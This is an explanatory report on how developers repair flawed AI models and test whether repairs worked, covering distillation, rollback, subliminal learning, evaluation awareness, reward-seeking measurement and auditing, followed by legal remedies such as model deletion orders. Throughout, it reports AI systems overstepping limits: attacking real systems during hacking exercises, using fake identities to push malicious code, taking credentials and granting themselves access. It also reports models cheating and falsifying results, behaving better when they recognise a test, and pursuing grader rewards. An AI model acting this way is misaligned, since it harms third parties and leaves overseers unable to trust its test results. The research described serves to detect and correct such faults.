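Here α controls how much of the old model the researchers discard, and β controls the strength of the noise. With α at 0 the student is an exact copy, and with both at 1 it starts from random weights. Larger values of α made the repair last longer but required more training to restore the model's useful abilities. At its strongest, the method produced a model that resisted relearning about as well as one retrained on filtered data, with 60% to 80% of the compute. It required labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data.

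Those figures come from small models and artificial tasks. The researchers also tried a milder version on Gemma-2-2B, an open model from Google. This version made dangerous knowledge harder to recover, but the model's score on a general knowledge test was 4.88% lower on average. They think a developer could avoid this loss by distilling for longer, since they used text amounting to only 0.015% of the original pretraining data.

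### Going back to an earlier checkpoint

A rollback doesn't need a relearning test to show that it removed the effect of the discarded training, because the old checkpoint never had that effect. The amount of training lost can be small, as with the three days that Anthropic discarded for Mythos Preview.

Relearning tests would still help a developer choose which checkpoint to return to. None of these studies measured how durable a rollback is, which probably depends on whether the fault had already begun to form by that checkpoint, as it seems to have in one of Schreiber and Goldstein's early checkpoints. A developer could train several checkpoints on the same small set of bad examples. If one learned the fault much faster than those before it, the developer would have a reason to choose an earlier one.

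### Traits that spread through numbers

A model trained from random weights doesn't inherit a fault from the old weights, but it can still pick up the fault from training data the old model wrote. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues discovered a surprising way this can happen, which they called subliminal learning.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. They told a teacher model that it loves cats and thinks about them all the time, then asked it to continue lists of random three-digit numbers, such as "378, 232, 489, 550". A program threw away any reply that contained anything except numbers and separators. They then fine-tuned a student, a fresh copy of the same model, on 10,000 of the remaining replies. The student never saw the instruction about cats, but in some cases it named the cat as its favourite animal much more often than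 before.

Filtering failed here because there was nothing recognisable to remove. OpenAI could fight its models' goblin habit by taking creature words out of the training data, but no word filter would detect a preference for cats in lists of numbers. To find where the signal was, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, counted how often a biased teacher began its replies with each number, then made new lists by drawing numbers at random with the same frequencies. In the small Pythia models they tested, these artificial lists passed on 40% to 92% as much of the preference as the teacher's own lists did. In OLMo models, the share was 5% to 36%. Earlier studies of larger chat models had found that shuffling the numbers removed most of the effect, so order probably mattered more in those models.

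### Does the student need the same starting model?

Cloud and colleagues found that the effect depended on the teacher and student sharing a starting model. Their explanation is that when two models start from the same weights, training one to imitate any of the other's outputs pulls its weights in the same general direction, even if the outputs are unrelated to the trait. Unrelated models store things differently, so the same pull should not produce the same trait. In support of this, *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports that attempts to pass a liking for cats, dogs or tigers between OLMo and Qwen models through numbers failed in both directions.

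Tang and colleagues showed that transfer does not strictly require a shared start. They varied the models' starting weights, pretraining data, size and design, and found some transfer in every case. With number lists, transfer was usually much weaker between different models. Among Pythia students that clearly picked up the preference, the probability of naming the animal typically rose by 35 percentage points when teacher and student were the same model. When they differed in both starting weights and the order of their pretraining data, the typical rise was less than one point, although a few students changed far more.

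A shared start mattered less when the student learned from the teacher's full probabilities. In this method the student writes some text, and the teacher supplies its probability for every possible next token. The preference passed between different models in 26 of the 30 pairs that Tang and colleagues tried. This happens partly because the teacher gives animal words a slightly higher probability even when no animal appears in the text, and the student can learn from that. Removing those words from the calculation greatly reduced the transfer.

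Distillation, as Lee and colleagues used it, also trains the student on the teacher's probabilities. Their results show that a new model can be trained without acquiring an unwanted ability, but Tang's results make it less certain that the model would also avoid acquiring a disposition the teacher still has. Starting from a damaged copy might be riskier than starting from random weights, because the student would keep part of the teacher's starting point, though neither group tested this directly.

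Other work suggests that subliminal learning is fragile. Nief and colleagues found it only when they used LoRA, a common shortcut that trains a small add-on to the weights, and not when they trained all the weights. Tang and colleagues did produce it by training all the weights of a small model, so LoRA isn't essential. Nief and colleagues also found that the effect usually faded when the system prompt changed. One student model named wolves in 50.4% of its answers under the prompt used in training, but in 12.9% without a system prompt, close to the 8.9% it had started with. As with conditional misalignment, a tester who left out the right prompt could miss the effect.

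*Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) found the effect beyond numbers, in eight other kinds of training task, with uneven results. When the task was summarising text, a preference for whales passed to the student almost every time, but a preference for giraffes never did. The researchers also developed a method that detected and prevented the transfer without making the student worse at its task.

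Most of this evidence concerns harmless preferences in small open models. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) also used open models that shared a checkpoint, and leaves large commercial models to future work. So it is too early to say how often a serious fault spreads this way in practice, but a developer can't rule out that kind of spread by searching the training data for bad content.

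### What OpenAI's declaration about Astra establishes

A new model can also inherit older models' faults by ordinary imitation, since developers often fine-tune new models on text from older ones. Redwood Research's review of the grading error notes that OpenAI sometimes does this. The reviewer was moderately concerned that the practice would make faults hard to fix in future models.

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), prepared for the European market, describes Astra as "not a modification or a fine-tune of a prior model". If that is accurate, Astra did not inherit any faults directly from the weights of GPT-5.6 or another predecessor.

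The same document lists GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 as sources of artificial training data. Two versions of GPT-5.4, Thinking and Instant, had gone through training in which graders saw their reasoning. One version of GPT-5.6, Sol, took part in the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI doesn't specify which versions it used, how much text they wrote or how it checked that text for inherited faults. This information can't establish whether Astra has a fault.

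OpenAI also used unnamed internal models for purposes including reasoning, coding and safety. Subliminal learning through ordinary text is strongest when two models share the same pretraining, and some of these models may have shared Astra's. At least one belonged to Astra's family, the model whose agents gave themselves administrator access to an OpenAI system in July. There is no evidence that it wrote any of Astra's training data, but a statement about prior models doesn't cover it, because OpenAI developed it at the same time as Astra.

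A more useful declaration would name the models that wrote the training data and the stage at which the developer used their text. If someone later found a fault in one of those models, the developer would know which of its newer models to check.

### Ranking the remedies

The table orders the remedies roughly from those that remove least to those that remove most.

| Remedy | What it removes | Cost | How long it lasts |
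|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguard outside the model | Nothing in the weights | Very low | Until someone takes it off |
| Further training on good examples | Much of the bad behaviour, but often not the ability or every cue | Low | From a few training steps to most of a later training stage |
| Unlearning | Some knowledge, more easily if the model learned it late | Low | Often tens of steps, but the developer can partly reapply it |
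| Distillation into a damaged copy | Most of an unwanted ability | 60–80% of retraining, in small experiments | Close to filtered retraining at its strongest |
| Distillation into a new model | Most of an unwanted ability, perhaps not a disposition | Close to a full training run | Close to filtered retraining in some tests |
| Rollback | Everything learned after the checkpoint | The training that the developer repeats | Permanent for the discarded training, if the developer also fixes its cause |
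| Filtered data and a new model | Knowledge that came from the filtered text | A full training run, plus under 1% for filtering | At least 10,000 steps in one study |

A more expensive remedy isn't always better. A rollback removes more than distillation does, and costs much less, if the fault entered late and the developer has a sound checkpoint from shortly before. If the fault came from pretraining, a rollback achieves nothing unless it goes back to the start. Filtering is the most durable remedy for dangerous knowledge, but a developer that wants to remove a tendency to cheat may not know what to filter. It would probably do better to change the environments that rewarded cheating and resume from a checkpoint that was never trained in them.

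Further training is still the natural first choice for a minor fault. It costs little, and even a shallow repair may be enough if the developer keeps control of the weights and retests the model after every later stage. For a serious fault, the low cost is a weaker reason to choose further training, because the developer may have to repeat the repair many times without learning whether the fault is gone.

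Developers can make the deeper remedies easier by saving checkpoints often, so that a rollback discards less training, and by keeping good records of which environments and older models shaped the training.

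## Can tests tell a repaired model from one with a hidden fault?

Suppose a repaired model misbehaves on a share p of all prompts. If a tester tries n prompts chosen at random, the chance of seeing no failure at all is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If a model's true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n prompts falls to 5% when n is about 3/p. A tester who sees no failures in n prompts can therefore be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below about 3/n. For example, 300 clean answers suggest that a model fails less than 1% of the time, but they don't show that it never fails.

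Finding rare faults takes much larger tests. The repaired GPT-4o in Dubiński and colleagues' experiment gave misaligned answers to 0.41% of prompts that contained a cue from the bad training data. Suppose 1% of users' prompts contain such a cue and the model behaves perfectly on the rest. It would then fail on 0.01 × 0.0041 = 0.000041 of prompts, or about one in 24,400. A tester would need about 73,000 random prompts for a 95% chance of seeing even one failure.

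A tester who knows the flaw can put the likely cue in every prompt, and then needs only about 730 prompts. Even a rough idea of the cue helps, since a tester with 20 candidates could try 730 prompts for each, or 14,600 in all. Some faults also show up much more often once the cue is present. When Dubiński's team mixed good and bad data in one training run, the cue raised GPT-4o's rate to 22.3%, so 12 prompts with the cue would probably be enough.

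These numbers hold only if the tester notices every failure. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, treats its counts of cheating as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some cases. If a monitor catches only half the failures, the tester needs twice as many prompts. Long tasks also make testing slower. According to Anthropic, the runs in which Claude models broke into real systems each lasted about 10 to 34 hours. At ten hours each, 73,000 runs would take about 83 years of computing time, although a developer could do many at once.

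### The fault that Anthropic's audits missed

Anthropic audits its models before release, but in September 2026 it admitted that those audits had not led it to expect misalignment as severe as the break-ins revealed. It had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that had no solution within the rules and mixed signs of a simulation with signs of the real internet.

Anthropic's first search for break-ins covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents involving six runs, or about one run in 23,500. But when the company simulated the conditions of the worst incident, which earlier tests had not included, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time.

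Anthropic has since added such exercises to its audits and expects that other gaps remain. It also now rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as "low", up from "very low", according to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1.

### A test built from the Hugging Face incident

OpenAI also built a test from an incident in which its agents broke into Hugging Face while working on ExploitGym. ExploitGym is a set of hacking exercises in which a model must retrieve a hidden piece of text called a flag. For the test, OpenAI took the hardest exercises and planted a second flag in a nearby system that the model had no permission to attack. Stealing this flag took real effort but was easier than solving the assigned problem.

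OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its production safeguards, targeted the forbidden system in 56% of tests, while GPT-6 Astra never did. Astra solved the assigned problem legitimately in 1.3% of tests and failed without cheating in the rest.

Sol's result shows that the test can detect the fault. A model that cheated as often as Sol would have less than a 2% chance of completing even five tests without cheating, so Astra clearly behaves differently from Sol in this situation. But Astra is a new model, not a repaired Sol, so the comparison can't show which change in training made the difference.

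A good score would mean much less if OpenAI had trained Astra on the test, as Anthropic's experience with honeypots showed. OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), its account of the model's abilities and safety testing, on September 3 and revised it six days later to explain how the tests related to training. The company says it did not build honeypot training environments to target this test or to reproduce the incident. It does penalise cheating and unauthorised actions in other training tasks, and describes the test as a check on whether that training carries over.

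OpenAI says it built two other tests only after Astra had finished training. In one, a second model has just blocked a command as unsafe. Sol tried to get around the block in 5% of runs and Astra in none. In the other, the tested model receives a warning, such as a message denying it access. Sol looked for a way around it in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. OpenAI says only that it developed the ExploitGym test after the July incident, so Astra may still have been in training at the time.

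OpenAI concedes that the ExploitGym test covers only two planted systems in unusually difficult exercises, and that a score of zero does not show that Astra would respect every limit elsewhere. OpenAI also replayed 54,218 past internal coding tasks. A monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 of Astra's attempts and 73 of Sol's. In one case, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and Astra took a secret key from a running service and used it to read Slack messages. The monitor flagged Astra more often than Sol for searching for credentials.

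### Critics of the zero

Some outside critics saw the drop from 56% to zero as a warning sign. They suspected that OpenAI had trained away particular kinds of cheating, or had taught Astra which kinds graders catch, without reducing its tendency to pursue high scores. A model like that would not cheat in a test where cheating is easy to detect.

A real repair would also produce a zero, so tests where misbehaviour is less obvious are more informative. Astra improved on those tests but was not perfect, which fits a real but partial repair. However, a model that had only become more careful might get similar results.

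A test that OpenAI did not design gives stronger grounds for criticism. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in UK AISI's own incident, Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the limits of a cybersecurity exercise in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. The model used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

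UK AISI then built a simulated version, in which internet access seems to have been left on by accident and earlier attempts at the exercise have failed. OpenAI reports in Astra's system card that Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs (12%). Its actions included writing malicious code for an open-source project and inventing identities to deceive the project's developers. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it still attacked outside targets in 2 of 500 runs.

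Astra's clean score on OpenAI's test therefore did not carry over to a fairly similar situation. However, Astra often considered that UK AISI's environment might be simulated, and sometimes correctly pointed out mistakes in the simulation. If it attacks only when it has correctly worked out that the environment is simulated, the 12% overstates the danger. UK AISI is running further experiments to find out whether this is the case.

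### When a model recognises a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it may be in a test. It can make a model look worse than it is, as may have happened in UK AISI's test, but developers worry more that it could make a model look better than it is. Apollo Research (2026), an organisation that tests models for deception, warns that a deceptive model that recognises tests might appear harmless in them but behave differently in use.

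A larger sample doesn't solve this problem, because the 3/n rule bounds the failure rate only for prompts like those in the test. Apollo's tests of Astra are an example. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, and Sol did in 36 of 100. When the prompt explained the harm that false labels would cause, Astra falsified none in 20,000 runs, so the 3/n rule puts the rate below 0.015% for that prompt. But across Apollo's tests, Astra mentioned in its reasoning that it was being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at one high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way, partly because it had only three days for testing.

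Models can also recognise a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, reports that in UK AISI's testing, Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes some runs of BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, in which the same model recognised the test and decrypted the stored answers.

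Anthropic checks its newer models' internal activity for unspoken awareness of being tested. A judge decides whether the model treated the situation as a test and let that affect a real choice. The judge found this in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) criticises the company for saying little about how, or how much, the awareness changed the model's behaviour. Without that information, readers can't tell how far to discount the audit's results.

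A developer can measure how much recognising a test changes a model's behaviour by telling the model that it is being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) took a task on which Claude models cheat and added a sentence saying that it was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the older Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. The author calls the work tentative, and the comparison covers only one environment. But a developer could easily run the same check on every test it uses to clear a repaired model. If the added sentence changes the results a lot, the model's scores on tests it already recognises are probably too good.

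When OpenAI replayed past coding tasks, Astra mentioned being evaluated in 9.6% of them and Sol in 2.8%. With every task in which either model mentioned it excluded, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. This makes it less likely that awareness of being evaluated explains Astra's advantage, though the models could have been aware without mentioning it.

A model can recognise a test and still misbehave. In the ExploitGym test, Sol sometimes reasoned about how OpenAI had built the trap, yet it attacked the forbidden system in more than half of all runs.

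### Better training or better recognition?

The question is especially hard to answer for a repaired model, because the repair may teach it about tests. In March 2026, OpenAI found that its reasoning model o3 increasingly reasoned about graders and oversight during one stage of training. On a set of alignment tests, the share of samples in which it mentioned being tested for alignment rose from 2% to 20.6%, although this stage included no alignment training.

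In one of those tests, the model records readings that exceed a limit and can falsify them to avoid a penalty. By the end of this stage, it misbehaved 95.2% of the time. After the rest of its training, including safety training, the released o3 did so 0.7% of the time. Reasoning about oversight also fell, from 54.9% to 2.7%. OpenAI could not yet tell whether o3 had learned to act well for good reasons or had only stopped writing down its thoughts about graders.

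XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about whether a similar improvement in newer models came from training or from the models recognising evaluations. Both explanations could be partly true. Anthropic's newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, took harmful actions in about 30% of the incidents it recreated, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5. Whenever the newer models took harmful actions, they had first stated, correctly, that their environment was simulated. Anthropic thinks changes to its training may explain part of the improvement, because adding alignment environments to RL reduced one of the underlying faults on a held-out test.

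### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI developed a test for one bad motive, which they call reward-seeking. A reward-seeking model does what it thinks its grader rewards, even against the wishes of its users or developer. For example, when a user asked for a random odd number and stray text in the prompt mentioned a grader that rewarded even ones, a late checkpoint from o3's training answered 4.

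Reward-seeking is hard to detect because the grader usually rewards what the developer wants. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that puts the two in conflict. The researchers fine-tune two copies of a model, each on thousands of invented articles, memos and other documents. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leaders want honesty. The other copy's documents reverse these preferences. Neither set describes how AI models respond, so the copies have no behaviour to imitate.

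Both copies then take the same test. In one, the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a restricted tool, but it needs the tool to finish the task. The researchers measure

gap = rate of broken promises when the grader rewards finishing − rate when the grader rewards honesty

A model that cared only about its developer's wishes would have a negative gap, because the developer wants the opposite of what the grader rewards. An early checkpoint from o3's training broke its promise 40% of the time when the grader rewarded breaking it and 24% when the grader rewarded keeping it, a gap of 16 percentage points. For a late checkpoint, the rates were 87% and 9%, a gap of 78 points. The late checkpoint looked honest when it believed graders rewarded honesty, so a test that gave it that impression would have missed the problem.

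Telling the model in the prompt what a grader wants would be easier, but a capable model may suspect a test. In one example, GPT-5.5 took the conflict for a test and therefore chose the users' preference. An earlier version of the method changed only one party's preference and also failed, because models assumed that the other parties would agree.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues checked the method on three models that they had trained to please users, graders or OpenAI's leaders (*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, 2026). On short programming tasks, it identified the right party each time. They also tried it on models that Redwood Research had trained to reward hack. The average gap rose from 33 to 86 points in one of these models and changed much less in a weaker reward hacker.

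The o3 checkpoints had no safety training, so the results don't show how the released model would behave. The documents can also change behaviour in unintended ways. On the early checkpoint, for example, both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking below its starting rate, perhaps because they discussed honesty so much. The measurement applies only to the kinds of task tested, because a model might chase rewards when writing code but not when chatting.

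A developer could use the method before and after a repair. A smaller gap afterward would be evidence that the repair changed what the model pursues. If the model scores well on ordinary tests but the gap stays the same, the repair probably taught it only what graders want. The developer would need access to the weights and, at the scale the researchers used, about 20 million tokens of training for each copy.

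### Searching for a planted fault

That method tests for a motive the developer already suspects. In an auditing exercise, one group plants a fault in a model and others try to find it without knowing what it is. In an early exercise in 2025, Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and gave it to four teams, three of which found the objective.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, ran such exercises on enough models to compare methods. They planted 14 kinds of behaviour, such as flattery and secret loyalty to a country, in versions of the open model Llama 3.3 70B. Combining two ways of planting each behaviour with two ways of training the model not to admit it gave 56 models. Another AI, Claude Haiku 4.5, acted as the auditor. It investigated each model, then made ten guesses about the planted behaviour, and succeeded if any guess was right.

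The auditor succeeded 35.5% of the time using only ordinary conversation and 58.0% of the time with its best tool. That tool used another AI to write many openings for the model to continue as plain text, outside the usual chat format. Success depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. With the best tool, the auditor found over 80% of behaviours learned from documents about the model, but the tool was much less useful when the model had learned from examples of the behaviour. Real faults often come from rewarded behaviour, so these harder cases may be more realistic.

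Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that its repaired model has a hidden fault. It orders an audit that would find such a fault 58% of the time and never raises a false alarm. If the audit finds nothing, the chance of a fault falls to

(0.20 × 0.42) / (0.20 × 0.42 + 0.80) = 9.5%

The clean audit roughly halves the developer's doubt. A real audit could reduce it further, because a person or a stronger model might investigate for longer, and an auditor of a repaired model usually knows what the original fault was. A real audit could also reduce it less, because every model in *AuditBench* had a planted fault, so the success rates don't measure how often an auditor would suspect a sound model.

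### Looking inside the model

Interpretability tools examine a model's internal activity and might reveal a motive that the model doesn't express. In *AuditBench*, they were less helpful than the best prompting methods. Sparse autoencoders, which OpenAI used to find its "toxic persona" feature, helped the auditor little. Adjusting the model's activity to make it more honest reduced the success rate to 22.3%. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the auditor often failed to use the evidence that tools produced, so it may be partly responsible for the weak results.

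Anthropic used similar tools to study the Mythos 5 break-in. The model had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation. Its internal activity suggested that it might have been less sure of this than it claimed, but Anthropic considered this evidence weak.

Anthropic learned more by rerunning the model from points in the original transcript with altered evidence. As the evidence that the internet was real became clearer, Mythos 5 acknowledged more possible harm but kept attacking, and it stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. By contrast, Claude Opus 4.7, which had attacked a real company in another incident, became much less likely to continue when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. A developer could therefore give the two models different repairs, then rerun the same altered transcripts to see whether each repair had worked.

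Evidence from a model's internal activity is more convincing when changing that activity also changes the model's behaviour. Højmark and colleagues report that Anthropic found signals inside Claude Fable 5 that tracked how easily the model could exploit its environment. When Anthropic suppressed a related signal about graders, the model behaved differently and earned lower rewards. This shows that the model's internal representations of graders affected its behaviour, even though it had not always put them into words.

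### What a clean result can support

A clean test result can support a limited claim, such as that a model cheats on fewer than one in 1,000 coding tasks of a certain kind. Even for that claim, the developer should first show that the test can detect the fault. The easiest way is to keep the flawed checkpoint and run the same test on it. If the flawed model also passes, the repaired model's score is not evidence that the repair worked.

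The amount of testing needed depends on how people will use the model. If they will give it N tasks and the developer can tolerate F failures, the model should pass about 3N/F tests without a failure. For 100,000 tasks and ten failures, that means 30,000 tests. If a single failure could be disastrous, the number of tests becomes impractical, and the developer has to rely on knowing the cue likely to trigger the fault, on limits to what the model can do, or on other kinds of evidence.

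Clean test results are also stronger evidence against faults that affect a model's behaviour everywhere than against faults that appear only in certain contexts. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone undetected. For context-dependent misalignment, it argues only that the expected harm is low, and it warns that such faults may be harder to find than the company expects. A fault that survives a repair is likely to depend on context, because ordinary tests would have revealed a pervasive one.

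Monitoring a model in use could catch some of what the tests miss, but UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. A developer that relies partly on planned monitoring to clear a model should therefore also check how often the monitor catches the flawed checkpoint.

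## Should a developer keep a well-behaved model that was made by breaking rules?

If a developer broke the law or its own rules to make a model, people may object to the developer keeping it, even if thorough tests find no fault and there is none. Their objections are about fairness and deterrence, so no test of the model can resolve them.

American judges face a similar objection when they exclude reliable evidence to discourage police misconduct. The U.S. Supreme Court now requires them to weigh that benefit against the harm done by excluding the evidence.

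### When deterrence is worth the price

In *Hudson v. Michigan* (U.S. Supreme Court, 2006), Detroit police had a valid warrant to search Booker Hudson's home for drugs and guns. The law required them to announce themselves and give him a reasonable time to open the door. They waited perhaps three to five seconds before walking in, and found cocaine in his pocket and a loaded gun in his chair.

The Court voted five to four to let prosecutors use the evidence. The police had a warrant and would have found the drugs and the gun anyway. The majority added that even if breaking the rule had led directly to the discovery, that would not have been enough to exclude the evidence, because exclusion would not serve the rule's purpose. The rule protects people from violence, broken doors and the indignity of a sudden entry, not their interest in hiding things that a warrant allows the police to take.

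The majority also thought that enforcing the rule required little extra deterrence, because officers gain almost nothing by entering a few seconds early and already face lawsuits and internal discipline. It thought that excluding the evidence, however, could free dangerous criminals and make officers wait too long at the door, which might get some of them hurt.

The Court gave more weight to fault in *Herring v. United States* (2009). An investigator in Alabama asked whether anyone had a warrant for Bennie Dean Herring's arrest, and a neighbouring county's database showed one. Officers arrested him and found methamphetamine and a pistol. A court had recalled the warrant five months earlier, but nobody had updated the database. A clerk discovered the mistake within 15 minutes, too late to prevent the arrest.

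The Court again allowed the evidence by five votes to four. It held that judges should exclude evidence only if the misconduct was deliberate enough for exclusion to deter it and blameworthy enough to justify losing the evidence. Deliberate, reckless or grossly negligent conduct can meet that standard, as can recurring or systemic negligence in some circumstances, but the Court found that one careless record did not. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, dissenting in *Herring*, replied that the threat of losing evidence also makes people more careful, and that victims of a careless arrest often have no other effective remedy.

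By this reasoning, a breach can count against a harmless model, and a deliberate breach should count more than an honest mistake. Repetition also matters. Anthropic has more than once let graders see its models' reasoning, which is closer to recurring negligence than to the single bad record in *Herring*.

The temptation to break the rule also matters. A developer that skips a safety review may release its model a month before a competitor, which can be worth a great deal of money. The police in *Hudson* had much less to gain, so the Court's reason for leniency does not apply to the developer.

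Leniency towards honest mistakes also encourages developers to look for them. OpenAI learned that graders had seen its models' reasoning because it built a system to search past training runs for that error. If it had expected to lose every affected model, it would have had a reason not to search. But a developer that avoids looking for mistakes should not get the same leniency as one that finds and reports them.

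### American orders to delete models

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, has ordered several companies to destroy models. *The Deletion Remedy* (Wilf-Townsend, 2025) traces the practice to a 2019 order against Cambridge Analytica, which had deceived Facebook users to collect their data and then used it to train ad-targeting algorithms. The FTC ordered the company to delete the data and any algorithms derived even partly from it.

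Everalbum ran a photo storage app and used its customers' pictures to train face-recognition software. The FTC alleged that the company had misled people about their control over this use, and had kept photos after telling customers that closing an account would delete them. A 2021 order required Everalbum to delete the photos and any models it had developed "in whole or in part" with the disputed data, even if it had also used public datasets to train them. The company could keep models that used none of the disputed data, and it could train new ones on photos from people who consented.

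In 2022 the FTC settled with WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, over Kurbo, its weight-loss app for children. Student Privacy Compass' *FTC Requires Algorithmic Disgorgement as a COPPA Remedy for First Time* reports allegations that the app's age check encouraged children to lie about their birthdays and that the company kept their data indefinitely unless a parent asked it to stop. WW paid $1.5 million and agreed to delete the children's data and any models built with it, but could keep models built only from adults' data. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *FTC COPPA Settlement Requires Deletion of Children's Personal Information* (2022) notes that the FTC may demand deletion even when a company's use of algorithms is not the real issue.

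The pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition to look for shoplifters, and the system wrongly identified customers as criminals. Under a settlement announced in December 2023, Rite Aid had to delete the customers' images and any models derived from them, and tell other companies that had received the images to do the same. But the software that misidentified people may not have been trained on those images, so a supplier could have kept the faulty model while having to delete another model that had been trained on them.

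In a review for the online law journal Jotwell, Margot Kaminski explains law professor Christina Lee's argument that the FTC has combined two remedies that happen to work in the same way. One takes away what a company gained by collecting data illegally. The other resembles a product recall, which removes something dangerous from the market even if its maker did nothing wrong. A recall can also start with a warning label or a small repair. The two remedies correspond to the two questions about a flawed model, and a well-behaved model gives a regulator no reason for a recall.

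The FTC has not applied the remedy consistently. In 2023 it ordered the camera company Ring to delete its affected models unless that was technically infeasible. That year it also accused Amazon of illegally keeping recordings of children's voices, which Amazon had used to improve its Alexa assistant. Amazon could not use the recordings in future models, but it kept the models it had already trained. It kept them even though the FTC alleged that Amazon had repeatedly discovered it was failing to delete other customer data and had not fixed the problem.

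The agency used the remedy again in January 2025, in orders against the data brokers Mobilewalla and Gravy Analytics. Its attitude may have changed since then. Law360's *US FTC could be headed away from data deletion remedies* quotes FTC commissioner Mark Meador as saying that people see such deletions as "the more extreme measures", though he also said all options remained open. He spoke on the day the FTC announced a settlement in which the dating companies OkCupid and Match agreed to stop allegedly deceptive practices.

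Most of these cases ended in settlements, and the FTC itself issued the order against Cambridge Analytica, so they don't show what a judge would order if a company objected. When Wilf-Townsend wrote, no court had ruled on when an agency may demand that a company delete a model.

### The European rule for anonymous models

European regulators pay more attention to what remains in the model. The European Data Protection Board brings together the national privacy regulators. Its Opinion 28/2024, issued in December 2024, covers three situations in which a developer trained a model on personal data in breach of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR).

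In the first scenario, the model still contains personal data and the developer keeps using the model. Regulators then have to decide case by case whether the original breach makes the later use unlawful. For example, if the developer claims a legitimate interest in using the model, the breach can weigh against that claim.

In the second case, a different company uses the model. That company must do appropriate checks on how the developer trained it, such as finding out where the data came from and whether a court or regulator has already found a breach.

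In the third case, the developer makes the model anonymous before anyone uses it. The GDPR then no longer applies to running the model, so the original breach should not make later use unlawful. If customers type personal data into the model, regulators judge the handling of that data separately. To count as anonymous, the model must leave only an insignificant chance that someone using any reasonably likely method could get personal data out of it, whether by examining it directly or by asking it questions.

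The third situation resembles attenuation, but anonymity resolves only part of the fairness problem. Suppose a company illegally collects a million CVs and trains a model to predict who will do well in a job. The finished model might reveal nothing about any applicant, yet its commercial value would still come from the CVs. Under the board's opinion, the company could lawfully run the model. Regulators could still punish the original breach with a fine or, if proportionate, an order to delete the model.

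In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR to say that companies may rely on legitimate interests when they develop and operate AI. If adopted, the change would make some legally doubtful training lawful, so fewer developers would breach the GDPR when training their models.

### Pirated books and the models trained on them

In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, an American copyright case, Judge William Alsup ruled separately on how Anthropic acquired books and how it used them in training. Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies of books for a permanent library and trained models on books from that library. In June 2025 Alsup ruled that the training was fair use, so it did not need the authors' permission, but he did not accept that defence for the pirated library.

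Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 for each of roughly 480,000 books, and to destroy the pirated files. The settlement, which Judge Alsup preliminarily approved in September 2025, did not require Anthropic to destroy any models. This fits his ruling, because he had objected to how Anthropic got the books but not to its training on them. The two sides negotiated these terms, however, so they don't establish that a court would have refused to order deletion.

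A payment this large can remove much of the gain from a breach. Even spread over all seven million copies, $1.5 billion comes to a little over $200 a copy, far more than most books cost. A developer that expected to pay that much would do better to buy the books. However, this calculation excludes the value of the time Anthropic saved, and a developer that thinks it will probably not be caught may still take the risk.

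### How much of the model came from the breach?

Supporters of deletion point out that a company usually collects data to build something with it. If a regulator takes only the data, the company keeps what it built. Wilf-Townsend adds that an old model can help to train new ones, so its owner may no longer need the data. A large enough fine could deter the company equally well, but regulators struggle to work out how large it must be, whereas deletion doesn't require them to put a price on the company's gain.

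He mainly objects that the FTC's wording ignores proportion. Read literally, it would require OpenAI to destroy a large language model over a single unlawful 500-word blog post. He also gives the example of Shakespeare, whose complete works come to about 1.2 million tokens, or about 0.000009% of the 13 trillion on which OpenAI reportedly trained GPT-4. Even if using the plays had been illegal, almost none of the model's ability to write software or translate documents would come from them.

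Deleting a model is supposed to resemble disgorgement, a legal remedy that ordinarily takes only the profit that came from the wrong. A penalty without that limit could discourage people from building useful models. It could also let anyone with a small claim threaten a company's most valuable asset and demand a large settlement.

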